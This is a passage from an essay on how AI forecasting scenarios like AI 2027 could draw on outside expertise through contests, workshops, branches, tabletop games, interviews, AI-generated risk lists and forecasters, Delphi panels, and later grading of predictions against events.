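The prize was also small for the work involved. By Kokotajlo's estimates, even a scenario a tenth as detailed as *AI 2027* would take one person three to six months. A $2,500 prize works out to about $100 to $200 a week over that time, and only winners receive it. Sun admires the format but told him that the research behind *AI 2027* was "a bit intimidating" and that she had neither the time nor the expertise to produce anything like it.

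The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, attracted far more people in 2022. According to *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), it received 144 entries and chose 20 finalists. The rules are in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*. Entrants had to describe a hopeful and plausible 2045 in which human-level AI had existed for at least five years, the United States, the EU and China were in an uneasy balance, and there had been no major war. Each entry had four parts:

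- a timeline from 2022, with two events and one statistic for each year
- two short stories, each about a day in somebody's life in 2045
- short answers to more than a dozen questions, such as how the world had kept AI under control
- an original picture, video or piece of music.

Jackson Wagner, one of the finalists, described some of the other finalists' entries. A seven-person team with backgrounds in AI governance wrote an entry that read like a UN report. A Kenyan team imagined "digital nations" replacing today's political divisions, and another entry included a four-page comic about a country that chooses its government by lottery. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) records that researchers from two Cambridge centres won second prize.

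Prize money explains part of the difference, since the institute's first prize was $20,000. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 submissions for prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. But *AI Fables Writing Contest Winners* reports that a contest for short fables about AI drew between 33 and 40 entries in about two months, though it paid its winner only $1,500.

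The task probably matters as much as the prize, and "write an alternative to *AI 2027*" is a much vaguer task than the ones these contests set. A contest for fables asks for something short. The Future of Life Institute gave entrants a form to fill in, a deadline, workshops and help with finding teammates. It also fixed the state of the technology in advance, so they didn't have to work out when AI would arrive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked for essays on a few big questions about AI and received more than 600, as he reports in *Blog prize winners*.

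The 144 entries might not have impressed Kokotajlo either. When the institute announced the contest, he warned that entrants would get their happy endings by changing things nobody can control, such as how hard it is to align AI. He compared this to asking people in January 2020 for hopeful stories about COVID. They would have imagined a less infectious virus and better masks, and a government that based its plans on those stories would have chosen the wrong policies. He advised entrants to start from a realistic future and then describe the actions that would improve it, however difficult. The institute's representative agreed and said it would consider changing the rules. *AI 2040* mostly follows Kokotajlo's advice, because its one large assumption is about what America chooses to do.

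Wagner confirmed part of this after entering. He admitted that new institutions such as prediction markets spread without effort in his own story. He was surprised by how gloomy many entries were about big companies and the climate, while many of their writers did not seem to know that aligning AI might be hard, which they could have learned from a one-page briefing.

Open contests also tend to reward people the organisers could have found anyway. Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who later criticised *AI 2040*, won the fable contest. Patel's first two prizes went to a professor of biosecurity at Johns Hopkins and the co-founder of an AI startup. The Kenyan team is a better argument for contests, because a team in California would probably not have thought to email them. But a team that needs to know about the Senate cannot count on a Senate specialist entering.

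A cheaper contest would ask for outlines first. For $6,000, a team could pay $300 each for the 20 best one-page outlines, all answering the same question, such as what happens after Congress subpoenas the leading AI company. It could then pay two or three of the writers a proper fee to write a full version with an editor. Free training could also improve a contest. Entrants to Existential Hope's $10,000 contest in 2026 could first take its free *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course*, which lasted an hour and a half, assumed no prior knowledge and led them through building their world.

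### Workshops

Many people who would never enter a contest will spend an afternoon at a workshop. Kokotajlo has run sessions in which everybody had three hours to write a scenario and another hour to read the others. The organisers printed the scenarios and taped them to a wall in order from the fastest future to the slowest, so that participants could walk along and read them. He says this made it easy for people to start talking, because they could see where their futures differed.

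Lifland helped run a more structured workshop. Participants wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence, then reviewed and revised their work in groups of three. For each stage, they asked how they would change their own forecasts if events had followed the scenario up to that point. Suppose stage two ends in 2028 with AI doing nearly all programming. If one participant would then expect superintelligence in 2029 and another in 2045, they disagree about what follows automated programming, and can stop arguing about when programming will be automated.

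Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback form thought the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Lifland thought the workshop's main benefit was getting people to do something they had been meaning to do. But participants' satisfaction does not guarantee that their scenarios were good, and only six people agreed to share theirs.

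Romeo Dean and a colleague later adapted the format for a student group. The students read and talked for two hours, then spent four hours alternating between silent writing and discussion in small groups. The organisers dropped the questions about changing forecasts and thought this was an improvement. They also asked the students to predict seven AI test scores, but concluded afterwards that three would have been enough.

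Writing a scenario helps because each year in it raises questions that an interviewer might not think of. When Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 post, he had to consider what would happen once millions of people were talking to chatbots and asking them about their feelings. He guessed that companies would train the chatbots to give dull, safe answers, and that customers would then demand more personality. He says he would not have thought of this without going year by year.

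The plan below is for 12 people and takes four and a half hours. It sets aside two hours for silent writing because Lifland's participants valued that most. A few days beforehand, the core team sends everyone two pages on what AI can do in each year of the scenario.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 13:00 | The organiser explains the starting point and sets one question, such as how American workers respond to job losses |
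| 13:20 | Everyone privately writes down dates for three events, such as unemployment passing 8% |
| 13:30 | Everyone writes five stages in silence, with a date, an event and a cause for each |
| 15:30 | During a break, the organisers print the scenarios and hang them in order of speed |
| 15:50 | Everyone reads the wall and marks steps they do not believe |
| 16:20 | Groups of three find the first step at which their scenarios differ, and write down each person's reason |
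| 17:00 | Everyone revises their scenario and marks the step they are least sure of |
| 17:30 | The organisers collect both versions and the three dates |

Paying the participants $100 an hour would cost $5,400. The single question follows Sun's idea of letting people write about one subject, and it matters because nobody can research elections, chips and wages in two hours. A team should also invite at least two people from the field it knows least about, so that if one labour economist is wrong about wages, for example, another can correct her.

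Two hours of writing will rarely produce anything a team can publish. Even *What 2026 looks like* needed weeks of further work after the workshop where it began. The most useful result of a short session may be finding a participant who is good at writing scenarios, and the team should set aside money to pay that person to continue.

### Branches

A newcomer can also continue somebody else's scenario from the first step they doubt. Kokotajlo calls this writing "fanfiction". They then don't have to forecast computing power or explain how AI learned to program. David Abecassis, who gave the AI Futures Project ideas early on, wrote such a branch, and the project links to it from its website.

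Another writer, Yitzi, published *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline* soon after the scenario came out. In it, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests slow the growth of computing power and delay rapid AI progress until the 2030s. The *AI 2027* team replied that such a delay could happen, since there is often a good chance that at least one of several unlikely shocks will occur (66% for three shocks with a 30% chance each). The team was less convinced by a story that contains all of them.

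The chance of all three shocks is higher than 2.7% (0.3³), which is what it would be if they were independent. A war over Taiwan would probably crash the stock market, since the most advanced chips come from there. A specialist on Taiwan could greatly improve this branch by starting with the conflict and working out which of the other events it would cause.

Branches suit subject experts who object to one step. For example, a former Senate staffer might doubt that Congress would stay out of the way. She could begin in July 2027 of the story, when the companies that have fallen behind ask for regulation, and leave everything about AI as it is. She would write only the next six months, covering who calls the hearing, which documents the committee demands, and what goes into the defence bill. If inspectors are inside the leading company by December, its managers can no longer decide in private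 whether to carry on, and the story may end differently. Two weeks of her time would cost about $8,000 at $100 an hour.

Someone who writes a new branch of a scenario has to accept everything that happens before the branch starts, including any mistakes. Anyone who continues *AI 2027* from the summer of 2027, for example, has to accept that one American company is far ahead, which Lifland himself now doubts. An expert who objects to the early part of a story should therefore see the outline before the team writes the rest.

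### Tabletop exercises

Role-play can draw out details that an interview might miss. Someone in an interview might have said only that an AI-designed lie detector was possible. Players in the *AI 2027* games found uses for one in treaty talks and loyalty tests, because each of them had goals to pursue. They also worked out why it would make a treaty credible. If both countries' leaders faced questions every day, a government could cheat only by hiding the cheating from its own leaders.

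Kokotajlo's team considered turning one of its games into the scenario, but decided to write its own story and borrow ideas. That was sensible, because a game also contains jokes, mistakes and decisions made under time pressure.

By the time *AI 2027* came out, the AI Futures Project had run its exercise more than 30 times. Most games ended with superintelligence. Every game had cyberattacks, some had an invasion of Taiwan, and a few reached a third world war. In another game, Intelligence Rising, usually four teams play AI companies and governments such as China and the United States. Its facilitators reviewed 43 games from four years, and Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports their main findings. Companies generally end up racing, and they often talk to governments about safety while neglecting it internally. Governments that think they are losing sometimes attack to stop the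 leader from releasing its AI.

Forty-three games that end in a race are much weaker evidence than 43 separate forecasts of a race, because the same designers wrote the rules for every game. If the rules reward the first company to build advanced AI, players will race. Every game in the *AI 2027* exercise begins just after China has stolen an American model, which makes it unsurprising that cyberattacks always occur. A team can check how much its rules matter by changing one and playing again, for example with three American companies starting level.

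In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) warns that role-play also depends heavily on the players' expertise and the facilitator's skill, and that gaps in the group's knowledge can derail it. For example, an AI researcher playing China's leader will rely on an AI researcher's idea of how that leader would act. To avoid this, the team has to give the role to someone who has worked with such leaders. RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises narrow the task by simulating a meeting of the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. The players are given one crisis and have to recommend a response. This format would suit former officials, who know how such meetings go but may have no opinion about the next ten years of AI.

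A four-hour game for 8 to 14 people costs $3,200 to $5,600 in fees, at $100 an hour each. Someone should write down each important decision and the player's reason for it during the game. Otherwise the team will remember events, such as a coup, but forget the reasons for them, such as what made the president suspicious.

### Interviews

The busiest experts may only have an hour to contribute. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, designed its *AI Pathways* project for such people. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both of its scenarios, using interviews with experts and several rounds of comments on drafts. In the first, society gets most of the benefits of advanced AI from powerful tools that do not act on their own. The second describes "d/acc", an approach that favours decentralised and defensive technologies.

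The institute names 13 contributors to each scenario. They include the economist Anton Korinek; Saffron Huang, who criticised *AI 2027*; and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Few of them would have entered a contest. Having only two authors also gave the scenarios a consistent style, which is hard when 26 people each write a chapter.

The authors report that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred the future with tool-like AI, at least in the near term. Denkenberger, commenting on the Foresight Institute's (2025) announcement, found this very interesting because a ban on AI agents had little support in his own survey of LessWrong users. The two groups answered different questions, but the choice of interviewees surely affected the result, since people who agree to help with a hopeful scenario about AI tools probably like the idea. None of the 26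 interviewees is listed as affiliated with a legislature, a government ministry or a foreign policy institute, although both scenarios need governments to cooperate.

The institute also says that the scenarios combine many views and that no contributor necessarily endorses them. This is fair to the contributors, but readers cannot tell which claims came from an expert and which the authors added to connect two interviews. Labeling each important step with the kind of specialist it came from would help, even without names.

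Petrini and Erkers gave outsiders another way to contribute by working with Metaculus to publish forecasting questions about milestones in each scenario. They offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments. The contest ended in November 2025, but anyone can still answer the questions until 2030. A reader with no time to write a scenario can spend ten minutes explaining why one milestone will not happen by its date.

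An interviewer working on a scenario should ask for events rather than opinions. An expert can answer "Would China accept inspections?" with a yes or a no. The author will get several steps to write down by asking, "It is March 2028 and the Americans have proposed inspections. Who in Beijing reads the proposal first, and what happens next?" The author should then send the expert the finished passage, because it's easy to misunderstand things in an hour's conversation. A team with money for six interviews might interview four people first, then two who disagree with them.

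### AI systems as contributors

AI systems can now do some of this work very cheaply. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they can list the consequences of a new technology, using four products: a chatbot companion, a talking toy that teaches children science, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app that matches people who want to die with providers of assisted dying.

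For each product, six AI agents with different attitudes, from alarmed to enthusiastic, worked through three rounds, listing immediate consequences, then what those would lead to, and finally the effects on society. The researchers gave the agents different attitudes because, in an early trial without these attitudes, more than 90% of the final consequences were bad. A typical run produced 27 to 47 distinct risks, depending on the product. The researchers also gave 42 experts and 42 members of the public the same exercise, some with AI help and some without. Experts working alone came up with 7 to 17 risks per product.

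Then 290 other experts rated the results. They judged 93% of the agents' risks to be systemic, meaning that the harm could spread through society, compared with usually between 12% and 43% of the risks from people working without AI. However, they thought the risks people came up with were more likely and more severe. The comparison is a little unfair, because the agents were given a definition of a systemic consequence and told to include one, and different experts rated the two lists.

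Many of the risks the agents listed are too vague for a scenario. One for the assisted dying app reads "Ethical decay spreads widely through societies", which has no date, cause or actor. Seven senior specialists who reviewed the lists found them wide-ranging, and some said the lists included risks they had never thought of. They rejected other risks, such as data breaches, because these apply to any AI product, and added 19 of their own. One specialist asked what happens if a child tells the toy that someone is hurting them, and whether a school or the police would ever find out. Another expected a grey market in lethal drugs. An author can turn either into an event, with a first case, a newspaper report and a new law.

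The agents were also weak on politics. For three of the four products, they produced at most one political risk, so they would not have filled the largest gap in *AI 2027*. Fröhling and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and newer models would do better. In a trial, GPT-5 produced about 50% more consequences. But somebody would still have to recognise the four or five that matter.

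The specialists said that with the AI's list, they didn't have to start from a blank page. But seeing it first may also narrow their thinking, so a team could give an expert twenty minutes to write her own list before showing her the AI's.

AI systems are also good at putting numbers on claims. Alexander's 2026 agenda for AI forecasters says these systems now match the best humans on ordinary questions. They caught up quickly, since a team of top human forecasters on Metaculus was still beating a team of the best AI forecasters in mid-2025, when it won its fourth quarterly contest in a row. But in May 2026, Metaculus's top humans were still ahead of any single AI. The most successful entrants in one recent Metaculus tournament spent about $1.40 per question, so estimates for a hundred claims would cost about $140.

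Someone should read the reasoning behind those estimates, because builders of AI forecasters report that their systems sometimes confuse units, or treat an open question as settled and answer with near certainty. Using several models helps if their errors differ. One successful builder includes Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because its forecasts are less like the other models'. Adding a human who disagrees helps for the same reason. Both methods help less when the forecasters share assumptions, as models trained on *AI 2027* and the debate about it may.

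Language models can also take part in games. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published by the CIA, describes a trial platform on which they play war games. A core team could rehearse a tabletop exercise with models to find confusing rules before paying 12 people to attend. A model can also play a Chinese minister on demand, but a team without a China specialist cannot tell whether it is playing the role well.

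### Choosing a route

Avin compares surveys, workshops, games and fiction, and concludes that no method is best. Methods that bring in more people usually make it harder to study anything in depth. A team should therefore decide which gap it wants to fill before choosing a method. The times in the table are rough estimates for one contributor.

| Knowledge gap | Route | Time | How to check the result |
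|---|---|---|---|
| How something works inside one profession, such as who approves an inspection | Interview | 1–2 hours | Ask a second specialist who has not seen the first answer |
| How leaders and companies react to each other in a crisis | Tabletop exercise | Half a day | Play again with other people or one changed rule |
| How one subject, such as unemployment, develops over several years | Workshop | Half a day | Have a specialist mark the steps that do not follow |
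| What happens if one step in an existing scenario is wrong | Branch | 1–3 weeks | See whether the author changed anything else to reach the ending |
| What people unknown to the team would write | Contest for outlines, then paid work | A day, then several weeks | Ask the author to fill in any missing steps |
| Side effects that nobody has listed | AI-generated list, reviewed by a subject expert | 1 hour | Drop anything that would be true of every AI product |
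| The probability of a clearly worded event | AI forecasters and superforecasters | Minutes | Read the reasons and the exact wording of the question |

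## Combining contributions and checking whether they helped

After the interviews, games and workshops, the core team may have a Senate aide's notes on a hearing, two economists' accounts of wages and a pile of printed timelines. It then has to turn these into one story. How much the experts improve the story depends on how much of it the team lets them change.

### Four degrees of influence

| Influence | What the expert can change | Who has the last word |
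|---|---|---|
| Commenting on a draft | Mostly numbers, wording and single errors | The core team |
| Paid criticism | Any part of the story, if the critic starts early | The core team, though the critic can disagree in public |
| Writing a section or branch | The events in that part | Usually the expert, within limits the core team sets |
| Veto over one subject | Any event in that subject | The expert |

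*AI 2027* relied heavily on comments, but the round with more than 100 commenters came only about three months before publication, when the draft was already complete. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the team spent the next couple of months working through the comments and building the website. Lifland told AXRP that the figures for computing power were fairly easy to adjust late, unlike the date of takeoff. Late comments could therefore correct numbers much more easily than events, although the scenario's weakest claims were about political events. Some people also saw only part of the text. The AI critic Marcus read "a little piece of it in draft", which is not enough to judge whether one event leads to the next.

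Richard Ngo worked part-time for the AI Futures Project for a year, mostly criticising *AI 2040* and suggesting improvements. The team adopted some of his points and rejected others, then asked him to publish the remaining ones when the scenario came out. The team did not review his essay before publication. Ngo told readers that the project had paid him and that they should not treat him as fully unbiased.

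These are good terms, because readers get the strongest remaining objections with the story. But a year's access did not give Ngo control over the story's structure. He advised the team to remove every date after the US-China deal, because nobody can predict how fast safety research will go or what citizens will vote for. The team kept the dates and put one of them in the title. Ngo is an AI researcher, so he could challenge the team's assumptions about China but lacked the specialist knowledge to replace them.

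An expert who writes a section controls more of the detail. Romeo Dean, for example, helped write the passages of *AI 2027* that used his forecasts of computing power and security. But even a co-author may not affect the plot. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the scenario's timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected. The story follows the project's faster timeline, so people who read only the story don't learn that FutureSearch disagreed.

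In many scenario projects, participants supply ideas and professionals write the stories. In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues call this a black box, because participants don't see how their ideas become a story. In their alternative, ten managers of a municipal energy and environmental company in Sweden spent a day on the future of recycling. Two groups each chose a direction for every trend on a list, such as whether energy would be plentiful or scarce. A facilitator entered the choices into ChatGPT, which drafted the scenarios while the managers listened to a presentation. The managers then discussed the drafts and helped revise them.

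The managers chose the inputs but did not write the text, and Persson and colleagues admit that ChatGPT is a black box too. The main gain was speed. ChatGPT had presented at least one trend as good news when some managers thought it was bad, and they could say so the same day.

Six of the managers later answered a survey. On average, they rated their sense of ownership at 3.8 out of 5 and the clarity of the method at 3.5. Three of the six thought the scenario they had helped create best captured the future. Persson and colleagues conclude that creating a scenario does not bias people towards it, but people choosing at random among the four scenarios would pick their own only a quarter of the time. Six people are too few to settle the question, and there was no comparison group working in the usual way.

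The study also did not test whether the managers' scenarios were better. Both describe recycling in 2045 without dating the steps leading there. A feeling of ownership is valuable if the participants have to carry out a plan afterwards, but in an AI scenario it could be a nuisance, because an expert may defend her section after the rest of the story has changed.

No outside expert seems to have had a veto over a published AI scenario. A veto would work best for claims about how institutions operate. If a lawyer says that an agency has no power to enter a data centre, the scenario should not show its inspectors entering one. A veto over outcomes is riskier. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) quotes Kokotajlo complaining that many economists rule out growth above 10% a year even with superintelligence. An economist who held that view could veto most of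 *AI 2040*. Anyone who uses a veto should therefore have to name the step that fails and suggest one that would work, and a second specialist should settle disputes.

### What to do when experts disagree

Averaging works well for numbers, as long as the forecasters do not all err in the same direction. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) combines three ways of estimating when AI will fully automate coding, based on AI companies' revenue, the length of the tasks AI can complete, and how much AI speeds up programmers. Each author decides how much weight to give each method and publishes a separate forecast instead of averaging with the others. A reader pointed out that Kokotajlo and Lifland were no closer to agreeing, even though Kokotajlo's date for AI that matches top experts was less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

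Averaging the dates in two specialists' scenarios can break the causal links in both. Suppose one specialist expects mass layoffs in 2028 to lead to an emergency jobs law in 2029. Another expects Congress to pass a law early, in 2027, and delay the layoffs until 2031. The average puts the law in 2028 and the layoffs in mid-2029. The first specialist's law now comes before the layoffs that were supposed to cause it, and the second specialist's law hardly delays them.

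A branch would keep both accounts intact and show that the team is uncertain. Lifland said *AI 2027* has two endings partly out of fear that a single ending would make the team look more confident than it was. But branching on five disagreements with two answers each would produce 32 stories. A team can branch only on the claims that the rest of the story depends on. For the others, it should choose one answer and mention the alternative in a note.

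Before writing a branch for a disagreement, the team should find out whether the experts still disagree after seeing each other's reasons. One way is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed for forecasting. A facilitator asks each expert the same questions separately, sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and then asks again. The anonymity lets a junior analyst contradict a famous professor, and lets the professor change her mind without embarrassment.

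*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used a version of the Delphi method to decide what researchers should study. The organisers invited 32 experts, and 15 took part. In the first round, participants answered four open questions. The organisers then merged similar answers, let the participants comment, and asked them to rate each topic from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. Twelve people completed the ratings. The organisers had a good deal of influence, since they chose whom to invite and which answers to merge.

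Delphi helps most when several people know about the same narrow question and would defer to one another in a meeting. Suppose five former congressional staffers predict when the first American law limiting the training of AI models will pass, and their answers are 2027, 2028, 2028, 2029 and 2036. The median is 2028, but the reason behind 2036 may be more useful to the author. Perhaps that person knows that two committees both claim jurisdiction and will block each other's bills. In the second round, the others might choose later dates or explain how a law could get around the committees.

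A variant called the policy Delphi tries to bring out opposing views, which suits scenario writers looking for different ways a scenario could branch. A tabletop exercise is better than any kind of Delphi at showing how two governments react to each other in a crisis, because players in a Delphi would have to wait for the next questionnaire to see each other's moves. More rounds do not always produce agreement, either. The worried and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study ended almost as far apart as they began.

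### The cost of added detail

Each detail an expert adds makes the whole story less likely if the story treats it as a fact. Suppose six experts each add two steps to a ten-step story, and every step is independent and has an 80% chance of happening. The chance of the whole story happening falls from about 11% to about 0.7% (0.8²²). Readers may still find the longer version more convincing, because a named senator and a dated hearing are easy to picture.

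An expert can also make a story more likely by fixing its weak steps. Suppose a lawyer rewrites three of the original ten steps so that each has a 95% chance. The chance of the whole story rises to 0.8⁷ × 0.95³, or about 18%. She can then add two details with an 80% chance each. The story's treatment of the law will be better, and its chance will be about 11.5%, close to the original 10.7%.

The steps in a scenario are rarely independent, so the team has to ask experts how likely each step is given the steps before it. An expert might give a strict AI law a 20% chance of passing in 2028, but a 70% chance if an AI accident killed hundreds of people the year before. If the story contains the accident, the team should use 70%. It also needs to count only the steps the ending depends on, which leaves out details such as a senator's name. The name is almost certainly wrong, but this matters only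 if readers take it for a prediction.

### Checks before publication

The first check is a log of what each expert changed. The entries below are invented.

| Claim in the draft | Expert's objection | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Congress holds no hearings on AI in 2027 | A hostile majority would hold one within weeks | Added a hearing in March |
| China's leader learns of an AI failure within days | Officials would delay the bad news | Delayed his response by two months, which changed the ending |
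| The economy grows 70% in 2033 | Builders and nurses would be too scarce | Kept the figure and explained the disagreement in a note |

The team should log rejected advice too. Ngo's essay partly does this for *AI 2040* by listing the large objections that the team did not resolve. It does not list the suggestions the team accepted, so readers can't judge how much a year of criticism improved the story. A log would also show whether the experts' comments changed anything important or mostly changed the wording.

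Next, someone who did not do the original audit should repeat it on the revised draft, because experts add new claims. For example, an expert might add that the March hearing matters only if the committee can force the company to hand over documents. The team can then compare the high-priority claims from the two audits. If the same three political claims still rest on guesses, the experts have not supplied the missing knowledge, however many of them contributed.

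Finally, the team should show the text to readers from the missing field who had no part in writing it. They could read the old and new versions of a passage, without labels, and say which is more realistic. One reader has a 50% chance of picking the new version by luck, but the chance that five readers all do so is about 3%.

### Scoring past scenarios by subject

Once the dates in a scenario have passed, the team can score its claims and see whether its errors are concentrated in subjects where it had little expertise. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) gives each claim 0 if it is wrong, 1 if it is ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it is right. A second score, from 1 to 5, records how hard the claim was to predict, so that authors get little credit for obvious predictions.

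The grader found 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 in Kokotajlo's 2021 post. The yearly results add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 of 9 claims completely right for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader had the impression that technical claims did better than claims about society, but did not count them separately.

The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The grader changed several scores after hearing from Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Readers disagreed with some of the scores. One thought the claim that excitement about chatbots would begin to fade in 2024 was "completely on the money", though the grader had marked it as one of the worst. Two graders who score separately and then compare their scores would catch such disagreements.

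Kokotajlo reviewed the same post with Collier in 2026. He had foreseen AI agents that browse the web and run for long periods, and had expected AI assistants to arrive in 2026. He made his largest mistake, the forecast about propaganda, partly because he assumed technology companies would keep favouring the political left. Several instead became more neutral or moved to the right. Collier added that, as she understands the research, people rarely change their core political beliefs. A specialist in political persuasion could have told Kokotajlo this in 2021, but might not have predicted the companies' shift.

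Some of his other errors were not political. He expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage, and he underestimated how many people would use chatbots. He also thought AI assistants would play video games with their users, and now says he should have worked out how little money that would make compared with the cost of processing the images. One of his correct predictions, that America would control chip exports, was political.

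The AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027* twice. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of events with the scenario's. For example, OpenAI's valuation took about six months to rise from $300 billion to $500 billion, three times as long as the roughly two months in the scenario. Across all categories, they put progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90%, and the AI Futures Project had published no later grading by late November.

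The table sorts some of the results by subject. The last column is a rough judgment based on the team's published biographies.

| Subject | Claim in *AI 2027* | What happened | Team's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's coding ability | 85% on a test of fixing real software faults by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Strong |
| Competition between US companies | The leader is 3–9 months ahead in late 2025 | 0–2 months | Strong |
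| China's technical position | About six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months | Strong |
| Company revenue | $18 billion a year for the leader by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion | Thin |
| Chinese politics | The government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it | Thin |
| American public opinion | AI becomes a more important issue to the public | No rise in the survey the team chose | Thin |

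Lifland and colleagues say their biggest error was about public attention to AI. They were also clearly wrong about China's government, though nearly right about its technology. But they missed the close race between American companies, which they should have known about, and did well on revenue despite having no economist among them. In his reply to Ngo's essay, Kokotajlo said that he had overestimated AI persuasion most of all, but that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted.

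Limited expertise also affects the grading. Lifland and colleagues write "We aren't China experts" before concluding that they would probably have heard if Beijing had merged its AI projects. Someone who reads Chinese government documents should grade that claim. Lifland and colleagues also suspect they chose a poor measure of public attention, because AI seems much more prominent to them than it did a year ago. A reader replied that their impression comes from an unusual group of people, and that he trusted the survey more.

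An overall score can hide all of this, so readers need the separate results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions in the first grading were about computing power, so counting every prediction equally gave an average pace of 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average the categories, which gave a lower figure. In a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts, a critic mistook 80% for the revenue score. Someone explained in reply that the figure combined revenue, which was ahead of the prediction, with company valuations, which were behind.

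A cluster of errors in one subject does not prove that an expert would have prevented them. Politics may be harder to predict than other subjects, and social scientists did no better than simple statistical methods when they forecast social trends. To judge whether an expert would have helped, a team would need to know how specialists would have answered the same questions at the time.

Very little such evidence exists. Besides the gradings of Kokotajlo's two scenarios, there is *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay about AI and competition with China by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. It counts three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that openly available models would fade, affects the essay's argument about geopolitics. None of these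 gradings compares a version written with subject experts to one written without them, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### A trial

Researchers could run a test for less than many forecasting studies spend on staff. Twenty teams of three AI forecasters would each write a scenario covering the next two years. Each team would also give probabilities for the same 80 questions with set dates, 20 each on Congress, Chinese politics, jobs, and investment in AI.

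For each team, the organisers would then choose two of the four subjects at random and arrange a day with a specialist in each. The team would spend equal time researching the other two on its own, so that extra work alone could not explain a difference between the two pairs. Random choice matters because a team that asks for a China specialist may already know more about China than most. Each team would then revise its story and its probabilities, and the organisers would keep the original and revised versions.

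Two years later, the organisers would compare how much the revisions improved accuracy in subjects with a specialist and in subjects without one. They would also ask outsiders who had not read the scenarios to list the 30 most important events in the four subjects. Judges who did not know which teams had received help could then check which of these events each story included. The second test is necessary because a specialist's best contribution may be an event that none of the 80 questions covers.

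At $100 an hour, a week's work from 60 forecasters would cost $240,000, and the 40 days with specialists would cost another $32,000. The trial's main weakness is that all 20 teams would write about the same two years. A war over Taiwan could ruin every team's answers about China, however good the specialists were, so the organisers should repeat the trial with a later starting date.
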